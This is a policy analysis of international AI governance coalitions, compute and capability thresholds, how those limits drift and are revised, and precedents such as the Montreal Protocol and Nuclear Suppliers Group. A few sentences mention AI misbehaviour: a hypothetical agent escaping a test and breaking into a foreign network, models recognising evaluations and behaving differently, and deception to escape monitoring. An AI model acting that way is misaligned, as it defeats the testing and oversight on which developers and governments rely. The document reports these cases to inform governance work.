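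Durante predicted in 2025 that expansion would depend on concrete mechanisms such as financing, standards or joint purchasing. But membership more than tripled while those mechanisms were still mostly plans. A likely explanation is that signing required very little of governments, so they didn't need a large or certain reward. If the working groups start to ask for burdensome export controls or investment rules, the size and reliability of the rewards will matter much more.

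Joining Washington's inner circle evidently didn't require Australia or Singapore to cut ties with Beijing. Days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation with Beijing in healthcare and manufacturing, according to The Standard. This flexibility makes it easier to recruit members, but it limits how much the group can do as a bloc.

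### WAICO and the two logics of membership

Any sovereign state can join China's WAICO, whatever its alliances or political outlook. Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. The Standard reports 37 members in total, while Sytnik's August count was 38. WAICO and Pax Silica are rivals, but Kazakhstan belongs to both, so joining one does not rule out joining the other.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a June 2026 draft paper by Guey, Bougault and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to place WAICO among other arrangements. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper compares fifteen AI governance bodies and texts and finds two approaches to membership.

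In the first logic, states that already share values form a club and write rules for themselves, keeping the group small so that it stays cohesive. The paper includes the G7 process in this category, along with the Council of Europe's convention and the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. In the other logic, an organisation is open to every state and attracts members with development and access to technology. It accepts vaguer rules so that more states will join. WAICO is the clearest example.

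Guey and colleagues then score each case on two main scales. Breadth runs from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. Orientation measures what a founding text emphasises, with each principle scored 0, 0.5 or 1:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scores +2.0 for orientation and 1.00 for breadth. The EU's AI Act scores −2.0 and 0.33, and the G7 process −1.5 and 0.30. The only other case with a breadth of 1.00 and an orientation above +1.0 is the initiative China announced in 2023, which WAICO is meant to turn into an organisation. The paper concludes that WAICO fills a gap in AI governance.

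WAICO's breadth score is based on its proposed design, because no official list of members existed when the paper was written. The paper says so and makes no claim about who would eventually join. The score therefore describes how many states could join, but readers may take it as a measure of how many have. The table lists the paper's scores beside the number of countries that took part in each arrangement, not counting the EU's separate seat or signature.

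| Arrangement | Breadth score | Countries | Share of 193 UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | 1.00 | 193 | 1.00 |
| WAICO | 1.00 | 38 | 0.20 |
| Bletchley summit | 0.60 | 28 | 0.15 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 0.30 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Evaluators' network | 0.25 | 9 | 0.05 |

By this count, WAICO is slightly broader than the Bletchley summit and far narrower than the UNESCO recommendation, even though WAICO and the recommendation have the same score. The values between 0 and 1 are also difficult to check. The paper's description of its methods defines only the two ends of the scale, so it is unclear why Bletchley gets 0.60 and the Seoul summit 0.55.

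The number of countries also doesn't show which ones belong. The Bletchley summit included both the United States and China, while WAICO includes only one of them. Bletchley was therefore the broader of the two for a rule on frontier models, although fewer countries attended.

A different problem with the orientation score is that it treats safety as the opposite of development. A text that gives full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none to rights, scores 3 − 1 = +2, exactly WAICO's score. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a body ignores safety, and the Chinese action plan that accompanied the WAICO proposal lists safety and controllability among its principles. The formula also adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that fully endorsed all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development.

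The entry categories don't quite support the two logics either. The paper's methods define four kinds of entry: by values, by capability, by region, or open to all. Its results label the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the BRICS statement as "club", a fifth category that the methods don't define. Bletchley also fits the argument poorly because it focused on safety but invited China, which a test of liberal values would have excluded. The paper classifies entry to the OECD's principles as by capability, but discusses them alongside bodies that select by values.

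Pax Silica, which is not among the fifteen cases, fits the two logics even less well. Its members share an interest in American-led supply chains but not a political system, and they give little attention to rights or safety. At least one more logic seems necessary, in which a powerful state chooses partners for a strategic purpose.

The paper is more persuasive on what WAICO lacked. Guey and colleagues gave it 1 out of 5 for organisation, with a point available for each of a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The July agreement has since added a founding text, one vote per member and a list of founders, which would probably bring the score to 3. WAICO's funding and its members' obligations are still much less clear.

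The paper predicts that many states will prefer an organisation whose only entry requirement is sovereignty. WAICO's growth from 29 to 38 members in under a month gives this some support. But 35 governments signed the American declaration on AI opportunity at its launch, and it came from a coalition that is not open to every state. Both required little of the states that joined or signed, which may explain the response better than the entry rules do.

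### The coalition of two

The United States and China do not need an accession rule for their talks because no other country can join. They belong because of the AI their developers can build and what their armed forces could do with it. This is the strictest form of capability test, and it brings together two governments that trust each other very little.

Their planned incident channel is a modest response to that mistrust, meant to stop an AI accident, or a misunderstanding about one, from becoming a security crisis. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick warning could change its response. Communication has so far depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, which works only if the right person answers in time.

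The two governments need to agree on very little about AI policy to use the channel, because each benefits from a warning even if it disapproves of how the other develops AI. Deciding what to report is harder. A government may reveal what its most advanced systems can do if it describes an incident quickly and fully, but it may warn the other too late if it waits until it understands the cause. Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident.

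The agenda grew in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would also work on sharing ways to test advanced systems, according to VOA, which cites Reuters. People briefed on the preparations also expected talks on managing misuse. Shared testing would go further than the incident channel, because it could help the two governments agree on whether a model was dangerous before anything went wrong. But like Chinese membership of the evaluators' network, it would raise the worry about helping a rival.

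The summit also led to an unwritten understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Standard says the meeting helped the rivals manage dangers such as the loss of human control over military AI, but describes the meeting's pledges on matters such as nuclear restraint as only symbolic.

Two years earlier, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement. The newer understanding seems to cover a wider range of military decisions, but it has no text, so nobody can tell whether "involved" means that a person must approve each strike or only that a commander sets the rules beforehand. Each government can also describe the understanding as it likes, and other states that want to adopt it have nothing to sign.

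Even so, no other arrangement in the opening table could easily have produced this understanding. WAICO excludes military AI, while Pax Silica and the G7 exclude China. A summit of 80 governments is a difficult place to discuss how two nuclear powers make decisions in a crisis. Two parties were enough to start that discussion, but they haven't yet settled the subject.

### What the entry tests select for

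A coalition that selects members by their AI capability includes governments whose choices can change the risk. These governments are also likely to be rivals, because they compete over the same capabilities that qualify them for membership. They may agree to warn each other long before they agree to limit their own AI development. Governments without frontier developers have no say unless the members give them one, even though their citizens would also suffer from a disaster.

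Limiting membership to allies makes it easier to share secrets, including how models fail and how thieves might steal them, but it tends to exclude the rival whose conduct worries members most. Because alliances serve many purposes, a government may join an AI coalition to improve its trade relations or please a protector. India joined Pax Silica while it and Washington were repairing relations, so its signature is weak evidence of its views on frontier risk.

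Members with shared values are expected to want similar rules, but a new government may want different ones, and its country usually remains a member. The United States helped write the Hiroshima code under one president and rejected safety language at summits under the next, and it stayed in the G7 throughout. A coalition that tests values only at entry, or that inherited its members from an older club, has no way to respond when a member changes its position.

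Willingness to join is the easiest criterion to meet and the least informative. A coalition that admits any willing state attracts governments that expect to gain from membership or to lose little by it. If the duties are light, that can include almost any government, as at Delhi. If the duties later become demanding, members that joined for other reasons can block them or leave. An open organisation could still do useful work on training, common vocabulary or access to safety tools, where each extra member adds something and a reluctant one does little harm.

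None of the five arrangements tests what a government has done about AI safety. Four of them admit new members, and a state can join any of these without having a law on frontier models, an institute that can test them, or a requirement that its developers report incidents. Velasco and colleagues come closest to such a test by suggesting that a core summit group could consider whether a country has rules on AI, though rules still in development would count. A test of conduct would be harder to pass and would probably exclude some powerful states at first. But it would give an applicant something to change before it joined, unlike a requirement that it be an ally or a G7 member.

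## How are capability and domain limits set, and why do they go out of date?

A coalition has to decide which AI models its rules cover and which dangers they address. Lawmakers have mostly set the first limit by training compute and the second by a short list of catastrophes, while developers more often rely on tests of what a model can do. All three kinds of limit lose their original meaning as AI improves, even if their wording stays the same.

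### The compute thresholds now in law

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model trained with less compute.

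California and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and both reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts both the original training run and any later training by the developer toward the threshold. Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer.

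Proposals for international treaties mostly have lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and one would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵. A low threshold leaves room for training methods to improve before a model beneath it becomes dangerous, but it also covers many harmless models. OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train and would have exceeded the lowest threshold.

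### Why lawmakers count compute

Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that dangerous abilities often come to light only after training, and sometimes after release. By then, a thief could already have copied the model. Developers know much earlier how much compute training will use. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer can usually tell whether a model will exceed the compute threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins.

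A regulator can also check the figure in two ways. One uses the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, from the size of the model and its training text. The other uses the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

For example, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations if they run at 40% of their peak for 100 days. The hardware method reveals less about the model's design, and a company that rents out the chips could confirm most of the numbers. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. When outsiders must guess some of the inputs, the results of the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. That is accurate enough to classify most models, but not those close to the threshold.

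### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold specifies something a model might be able to do and the safeguards its developer must have in place if it can. Nine of the 12 company policies that METR surveyed in 2025 had such thresholds, and eight set conditions for stopping development.

OpenAI's policy has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models need them during development too.

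Microsoft and OpenAI both use the terms "High" and "Critical" but define them differently. Under Microsoft's policy, a model that helps someone with a general science education make a known weapon is High, and one that helps a low-skilled person do so is Critical. A test on volunteers with one year of college biology could therefore put a model at High under OpenAI's policy and at Critical under Microsoft's. If a coalition told its members to pause at "Critical", the threshold would differ between members unless the coalition also wrote a common definition.

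Capability thresholds track danger more closely than compute thresholds do, because they cover a small model that can help make a pathogen and exclude a huge one that can't. But it is hard to determine which models have dangerous capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to design evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that UK AISI says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Most regulators that use compute thresholds therefore use them to choose which models to test.

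### How far a fixed line drifts

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute ÷ aᵗ

If efficiency improves threefold each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations takes about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it takes about 4.6 × 10²². A limit still set at 10²⁵ would then be 27 times too high to cover that ability in the first case and 216 times too high in the second.

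The real rate is uncertain. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Erben and colleagues cite, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Its range of five to fourteen months corresponds to yearly improvements of 5.3 to 1.8 times. The study measured how well models predict text, so the rate for a particular dangerous capability could differ. Better estimates are hard to get because researchers would have to repeat very large training runs with older methods, and because breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

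The largest training runs keep growing. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024. The table uses the lower figure and starts with the largest run exactly at the limit.

| Years after the line was set | Largest training run, growing 4 times a year | Compute for the original ability, efficiency up 3 times a year | Compute for the original ability, efficiency up 6 times a year |
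|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After three years, the largest training run uses 64 times the threshold compute, so the rule covers every developer within a factor of 64 of the leader. But by then, anyone with a small fraction of the threshold compute can build a model with the capability that the threshold was originally set to catch. The rule therefore covers more models each year but still misses some that are as capable as those it was written for.

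In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Only a handful of models exceed the American states' threshold of 10²⁶, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Should the line go up or down?

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should rise with the largest training runs if a regulator wants to examine the most advanced models, but fall as efficiency improves if the regulator wants to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. After three years in the table's middle case, the two thresholds would be 6.4 × 10²⁶ and 3.7 × 10²³, more than 1,700 times apart.

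Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that rises as the most advanced models improve. They recommend that the EU raise its compute threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator has limited staff to evaluate them. Lowering the threshold would cover many older models that have proved harmless. They add that some dangers shrink as society prepares for them, for example when other AI systems help repair software flaws that a capable model could exploit.

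Their approach has a drawback that matters more for some dangers than for others. Suppose the line is always one tenth of the largest run, and the largest run grows fourfold each year. An ability that first appears in the largest run then stays above the line for only about 11 months if efficiency improves threefold each year, and for about nine months if it improves sixfold. After that, developers can reach the ability with runs below the line. This delay may be long enough to prepare defences against a cyberattack technique, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons, which are closer to a weakest-link risk. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in their law, which says that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

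Erben and colleagues also write that developers could make compute thresholds useless altogether by reusing an existing model and making it much more capable through further training that hardly adds to total compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. That conclusion has looked a little less secure since Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the company's more capable o3. Developers also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when it is in use, which a count of training compute leaves out.

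Revenue thresholds also go out of date. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* quotes a critic of the Illinois bill, who argued that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. Inflation and growth will push more companies over that threshold even if their models are no more dangerous, while a new company could build a very capable model before it has any revenue.

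### How capability tests wear out

A capability threshold can keep the same wording for years while the tests used to check it stop working. The simplest cause is saturation, when the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks). The benchmark then can't show whether a new model is slightly or far better than the last one. Benchmarks with public questions saturate sooner because the questions end up in the training data of later models.

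Saturation is especially damaging to tests for dangerous abilities. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that such tests are better at ruling danger out than at proving it. A model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't guide a beginner through making a pathogen, but a model that answers them all may not be able to either. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule danger out. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial in which some beginners have the model's help and others don't. Such trials take so long that the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

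Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often mentioned this in its written reasoning. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could appear safer or less capable than it is. Reusing a test makes it easier to recognise, since published descriptions of it also enter the training data. California's lawmakers seem to have considered this problem. Under their law, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is a critical safety incident if it does so in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

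Scoring also causes disputes. In the evaluators' network's language exercise, an AI judge and human graders disagreed about almost a fifth of the Japanese answers. Testers of dangerous abilities face a more basic choice about what to compare the model with. OpenAI measures how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline helps testers notice when many small improvements together take models past a dangerous level, which they could miss if they compared each model only with its predecessor. But the baseline becomes harder to reproduce each year, because few volunteers will remember how to work with only the tools of 2021.

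When a test stops being informative, the effect depends on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will need to show that a model is dangerous before they intervene, so an uninformative test would leave the developer free to continue. Miotti and Wasil, who proposed the treaty threshold of 10²¹, want developers to produce evidence that a model is safe, which would mean waiting until someone designed a better test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly addresses the problem. Developers that sign it must define, for each risk, at least one level that their model has not yet reached, so there is always a higher level to test for.

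### Why the lists of dangers are short

Based on a count of METR's list, the policies it compared cover largely the same dangers. California's law also covers most of those dangers.

| Danger | Company policies that include it, out of 12 | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | Included, along with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattack | 11 | Included if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
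| Automated AI research | 6 | Not listed |
| Loss of control, or a model acting autonomously | 5 | Included |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | Not listed |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Not listed |

These dangers are a natural starting point for an agreement. Nearly all governments already oppose biological weapons and attacks on hospitals or power grids, whatever they think about free speech or fairness. The harm can cross borders, which gives each government a reason to care about other countries' models. These dangers also tend to grow with a model's general ability, so a compute threshold suits them better than it suits discrimination. A very small program can reject job applicants unfairly, and a rule about hiring would deal with that better than one about frontier models.

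Automated AI research differs from the other items because it harms nobody directly. The companies list it because a model that speeds up AI development could bring on the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. The lack of direct harm may explain why the American laws, which define catastrophe by the harm caused, leave it out. California's definition requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

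Such a definition can exclude a lot. A thousand separate frauds that cost $2 million each would do twice the required damage, but they would not count because the damage must come from a single incident. The cyberattack clause also excludes a model that a skilled criminal supervises throughout, since it covers models that attack on their own initiative.

Negotiation tends to make lists narrower still. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers folded the bill's definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk" and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In the final text, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights, the developer might therefore have nothing to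 report under this clause until someone had been hurt. An early-warning system between governments would need such thefts to be reported before they cause harm.

### The military exclusion

The American state laws don't count risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The EU AI Act leaves out AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and WAICO covers only civilian AI.

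Governments have practical reasons for these exclusions. An inspector who tests a military system learns what it can do, and few states would give that knowledge to a coalition that included a rival. In the EU, each member state is responsible for its own national security, so a law that covered it might never have passed. Governments may therefore need these exclusions to reach any agreement on civilian models.

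The same frontier model can write marketing copy and help plan an air strike, so only its use makes it civilian or military. If a company sells a model to the public and to a defence ministry, the civilian rules still require it to test the public version. If a ministry had a model built solely for itself, the EU's rules would not apply, although the model could escape its operators' control as easily as a commercial one. As civilian rules become more demanding, developers will have more reason to move their riskiest work into defence contracts. A coalition could reduce this incentive by exempting particular military uses from its rules but still covering the training of large models, whoever pays for it.

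### Who can move a limit

Every limit goes out of date, so the procedure for changing it matters about as much as its starting value. The main procedures differ in how quickly they work and who can veto a change.

| Procedure | How fast it acts | Who can block a change | How it could be used to loosen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number fixed in a treaty or statute | Months to years | Any state whose consent is needed, or a majority in the legislature | Refuse to amend the number while capable models slip under it |
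| Delegated authority | About three to six months after a decision in the EU | The authority itself, or the bodies that oversee it | Raise the line as a technical update, with little public debate |
| Technical body | As soon as its experts agree | The government that receives the advice | Appoint sympathetic experts, or give them selective data |
| Scheduled review | Every few months to every year, plus time to act on the result | Whoever must adopt the recommendation | Time releases and disclosures around the review |
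| Automatic expiry | On a date known in advance | Anyone who can block renewal | Stall until the rule lapses |

**A fixed numerical limit** gives developers the most certainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets its training caps this way. Under the usual law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so if a coalition changed its limit, some members could be bound by the new limit and others by the old one. The Montreal Protocol avoids this for some changes with a special adjustment procedure.

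Legislatures can act quickly when they want to. The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council adopted them on 8 July as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the amendments delay many rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months. They also ban two kinds of abusive imagery and leave the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. An approaching deadline helped the EU change its law in about eight months, but a compute threshold that slowly goes out of date creates no such deadline.

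**Delegation** is the EU's main method for updating its compute threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Under the Act's *Chapter XI*, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The change then takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

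These checks do much more to prevent a bad change than to prevent inaction. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria could matter more in the long run because they help the Commission catch capable models that used little compute. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update by April, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold seems to have stayed at 10²⁵ since then.

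An update could also weaken the rule. The "state of the art" standard follows the best models, so it mostly supports raising the threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would let about as much additional capability fall below it as two years of efficiency gains would. The Commission could present the change as routine maintenance, and it might be reasonable for a regulator short of staff, but it would still narrow the law's scope.

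California's legislators have been more wary of delegating these decisions. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have let a state body change which models the bill covered, starting in 2027, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the governor vetoed it. Under the law that passed a year later, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

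A technical body can deal with individual models without changing the general rule. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the EU has appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts for two-year terms. If the panel suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, it can send the Commission a formal alert, even if the model is below the 10²⁵ threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. This partly compensates for the threshold going out of date. The panel cannot force the Commission to act, and whoever chooses its members has considerable influence over which models it worries about. The Commission allows at most three nationals of each country on the panel, which makes it harder for one government to dominate but no harder for one industry to do so.

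**Scheduled reviews** at least ensure that someone considers whether the limits need updating. Erben and colleagues suggest two a year, because the largest training runs roughly double in size every six months. Miotti and Wasil propose that treaty members meet at least once a year, and other researchers want reviews every couple of months. California's annual recommendations are due starting in January 2027. In the bill text before final passage, the first report under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* was not due until January 2029. At fourfold annual growth, the largest run would be 16 times bigger by then than when the law took effect.

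A developer that knows the date of a review can hold back an efficiency breakthrough until afterwards, so that the reviewers see no reason to lower the limit. Erben and colleagues discuss a formula that would always set the limit at one tenth of the largest known training run, which would remove the need for a meeting and prevent governments from delaying changes. However, a developer could raise the limit for everyone by announcing an enormous run, and the formula would not account for efficiency gains. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert regulator, with published forecasts of where the limit is likely to go so that developers can plan.

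**Automatic expiry**, often called a sunset clause, forces members to decide whether to renew a rule. The EU has a mild version. The Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. Under an ordinary sunset clause, a rule ends unless members renew it, so in a coalition that decides by consensus, a single reluctant member could end a safety limit by refusing to discuss it. Negotiators could reverse this by writing a stricter number into the agreement, which would take effect if members failed to renew the current one. Stalling would then tighten the rule, although states that expected to want a looser limit later would have less reason to sign.

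## What happened to the scope of earlier coalitions?

Governments chose between these procedures long before they tried to limit AI. Since 1949, small groups of states have set joint rules on strategic exports, satellites, ozone-destroying chemicals and money laundering. Two of the groups grew to include most countries. Another persuaded most non-members to follow its rules without letting them join. Three have hardly grown since 2013, and one dissolved.

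| Coalition | Founders | Members | Main changes of scope | How it changes its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949) | 7 countries | 17 when it ended in 1994 | Shorter export lists in 1954 and 1958 | Unanimity |
| Intelsat (1964) | 11 countries | More than 140 by 2001 | Permanent agreement in 1973 | Interim terms, with talks due by a set date |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1974) | 7 countries | 48 | Dual-use goods in 1992, exemption for India in 2008 | Consensus |
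| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 24 countries and the European Economic Community | 198 | New chemicals in 1990, 1992, 1999 and 2016 | Adjustments bind all parties, amendments need ratification |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 7 countries | 35 | Missiles for chemical and biological weapons in 1992 | Consensus |
| Financial Action Task Force (1989) | 16 | 40, with Russia suspended | Terrorist finance in 2001, proliferation finance in 2012 | Consensus |
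| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | 33 countries | 42 | Hacking software in 2013 | Consensus |

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol started with few chemicals but with most of the countries that used them. Its first limits covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans) and three halons (used in fire extinguishers). It could enter into force only after at least 11 parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

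Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) traces how the treaty's list of controlled substances grew. The parties added ten more CFCs and two solvents in 1990. In 1992 they added the pesticide methyl bromide and the HCFCs, which had replaced some CFCs. The Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2016. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate strongly, and companies had adopted them to replace HCFCs. The treaty therefore came to cover a climate problem that it had helped to create.

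The parties have two ways to change the rules. An adjustment changes how much of a listed chemical countries may make or use, and by when. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), an adjustment goes through four steps:

1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
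4. The decision binds every party, including those that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice of it.

This procedure tightened the limit on CFCs. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992, which no parliament had to ratify, required them to cut it to a quarter of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, with narrow exceptions.

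Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which is much slower and binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019, and UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 ratifications in November 2025. A year later there were 176, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Ten years after the parties adopted the text, 22 of them still had not ratified it.

The parties have apparently never used the two-thirds vote. In July 2026, when a dispute over committee seats seemed likely to end in a vote, the head of the secretariat said it would be the first under the protocol. The parties then settled the dispute by acclamation. The possibility of a vote probably still matters, because a country that knows the others can outvote it has little to gain by holding out for a concession.

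Members had to stop importing the original chemicals from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* exempts an outsider that meets all the limits and reports its data. An outsider's treatment therefore depends on what it does as well as what it has signed. None of the five AI arrangements compared earlier works this way. A country that refuses an amendment counts as an outsider for the chemicals that amendment covers. For HFCs, however, the trade bans start only in 2033, so the 176 ratifications came before any penalty applied.

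Poorer countries also got more time and money. They could increase their use of the chemicals for some years before their own limits began, and since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has paid their extra costs of complying. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–26. KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that the next three years would require $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. Australia and the United States had argued in July that the previous funding far exceeded what recipients needed, and the leftover money gives that argument some support.

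The list of chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol has grown, but with resistance. In July 2026 Lesotho asked for a scientific and technical assessment of nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the protocol, and then withdrew the request. Much of the gas comes from fertiliser, for which farmers have no substitute as convenient as those that replaced CFCs.

### Nuclear and missile suppliers

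In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it and heavy water from the United States. American officials wanted the main exporters of nuclear technology to agree on conditions for selling it. According to the Wilson Center's collection of declassified documents, *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976*, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states over a large public conference. The group's seven founders included the Soviet Union, which Washington had wanted to include from the beginning.

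France was the hardest to recruit. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it feared that other countries would accuse it of joining a "cartel". The United States needed France because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus, and France agreed to take part.

That promise also let France keep the rules weak. Canada wanted members to sell only to countries that accepted "full-scope safeguards", meaning international inspection of all their nuclear activities, not just the imported equipment. France objected, and the first guidelines left the requirement out. The group stopped meeting in 1978, partly because members still disagreed about the requirement.

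Eleven countries joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group between 1980 and 1990, according to the group's own list, even though it held no regular meetings in that period. Growth in membership is therefore poor evidence that a coalition is doing more.

The group became active again after the Gulf War of 1990–91, which revealed how far Iraq had got with a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had bought many dual-use goods (those with both civilian and nuclear uses), which the group did not control. In 1992 the members adopted guidelines for such goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. France joined the NPT that year, which greatly weakened its earlier objection.

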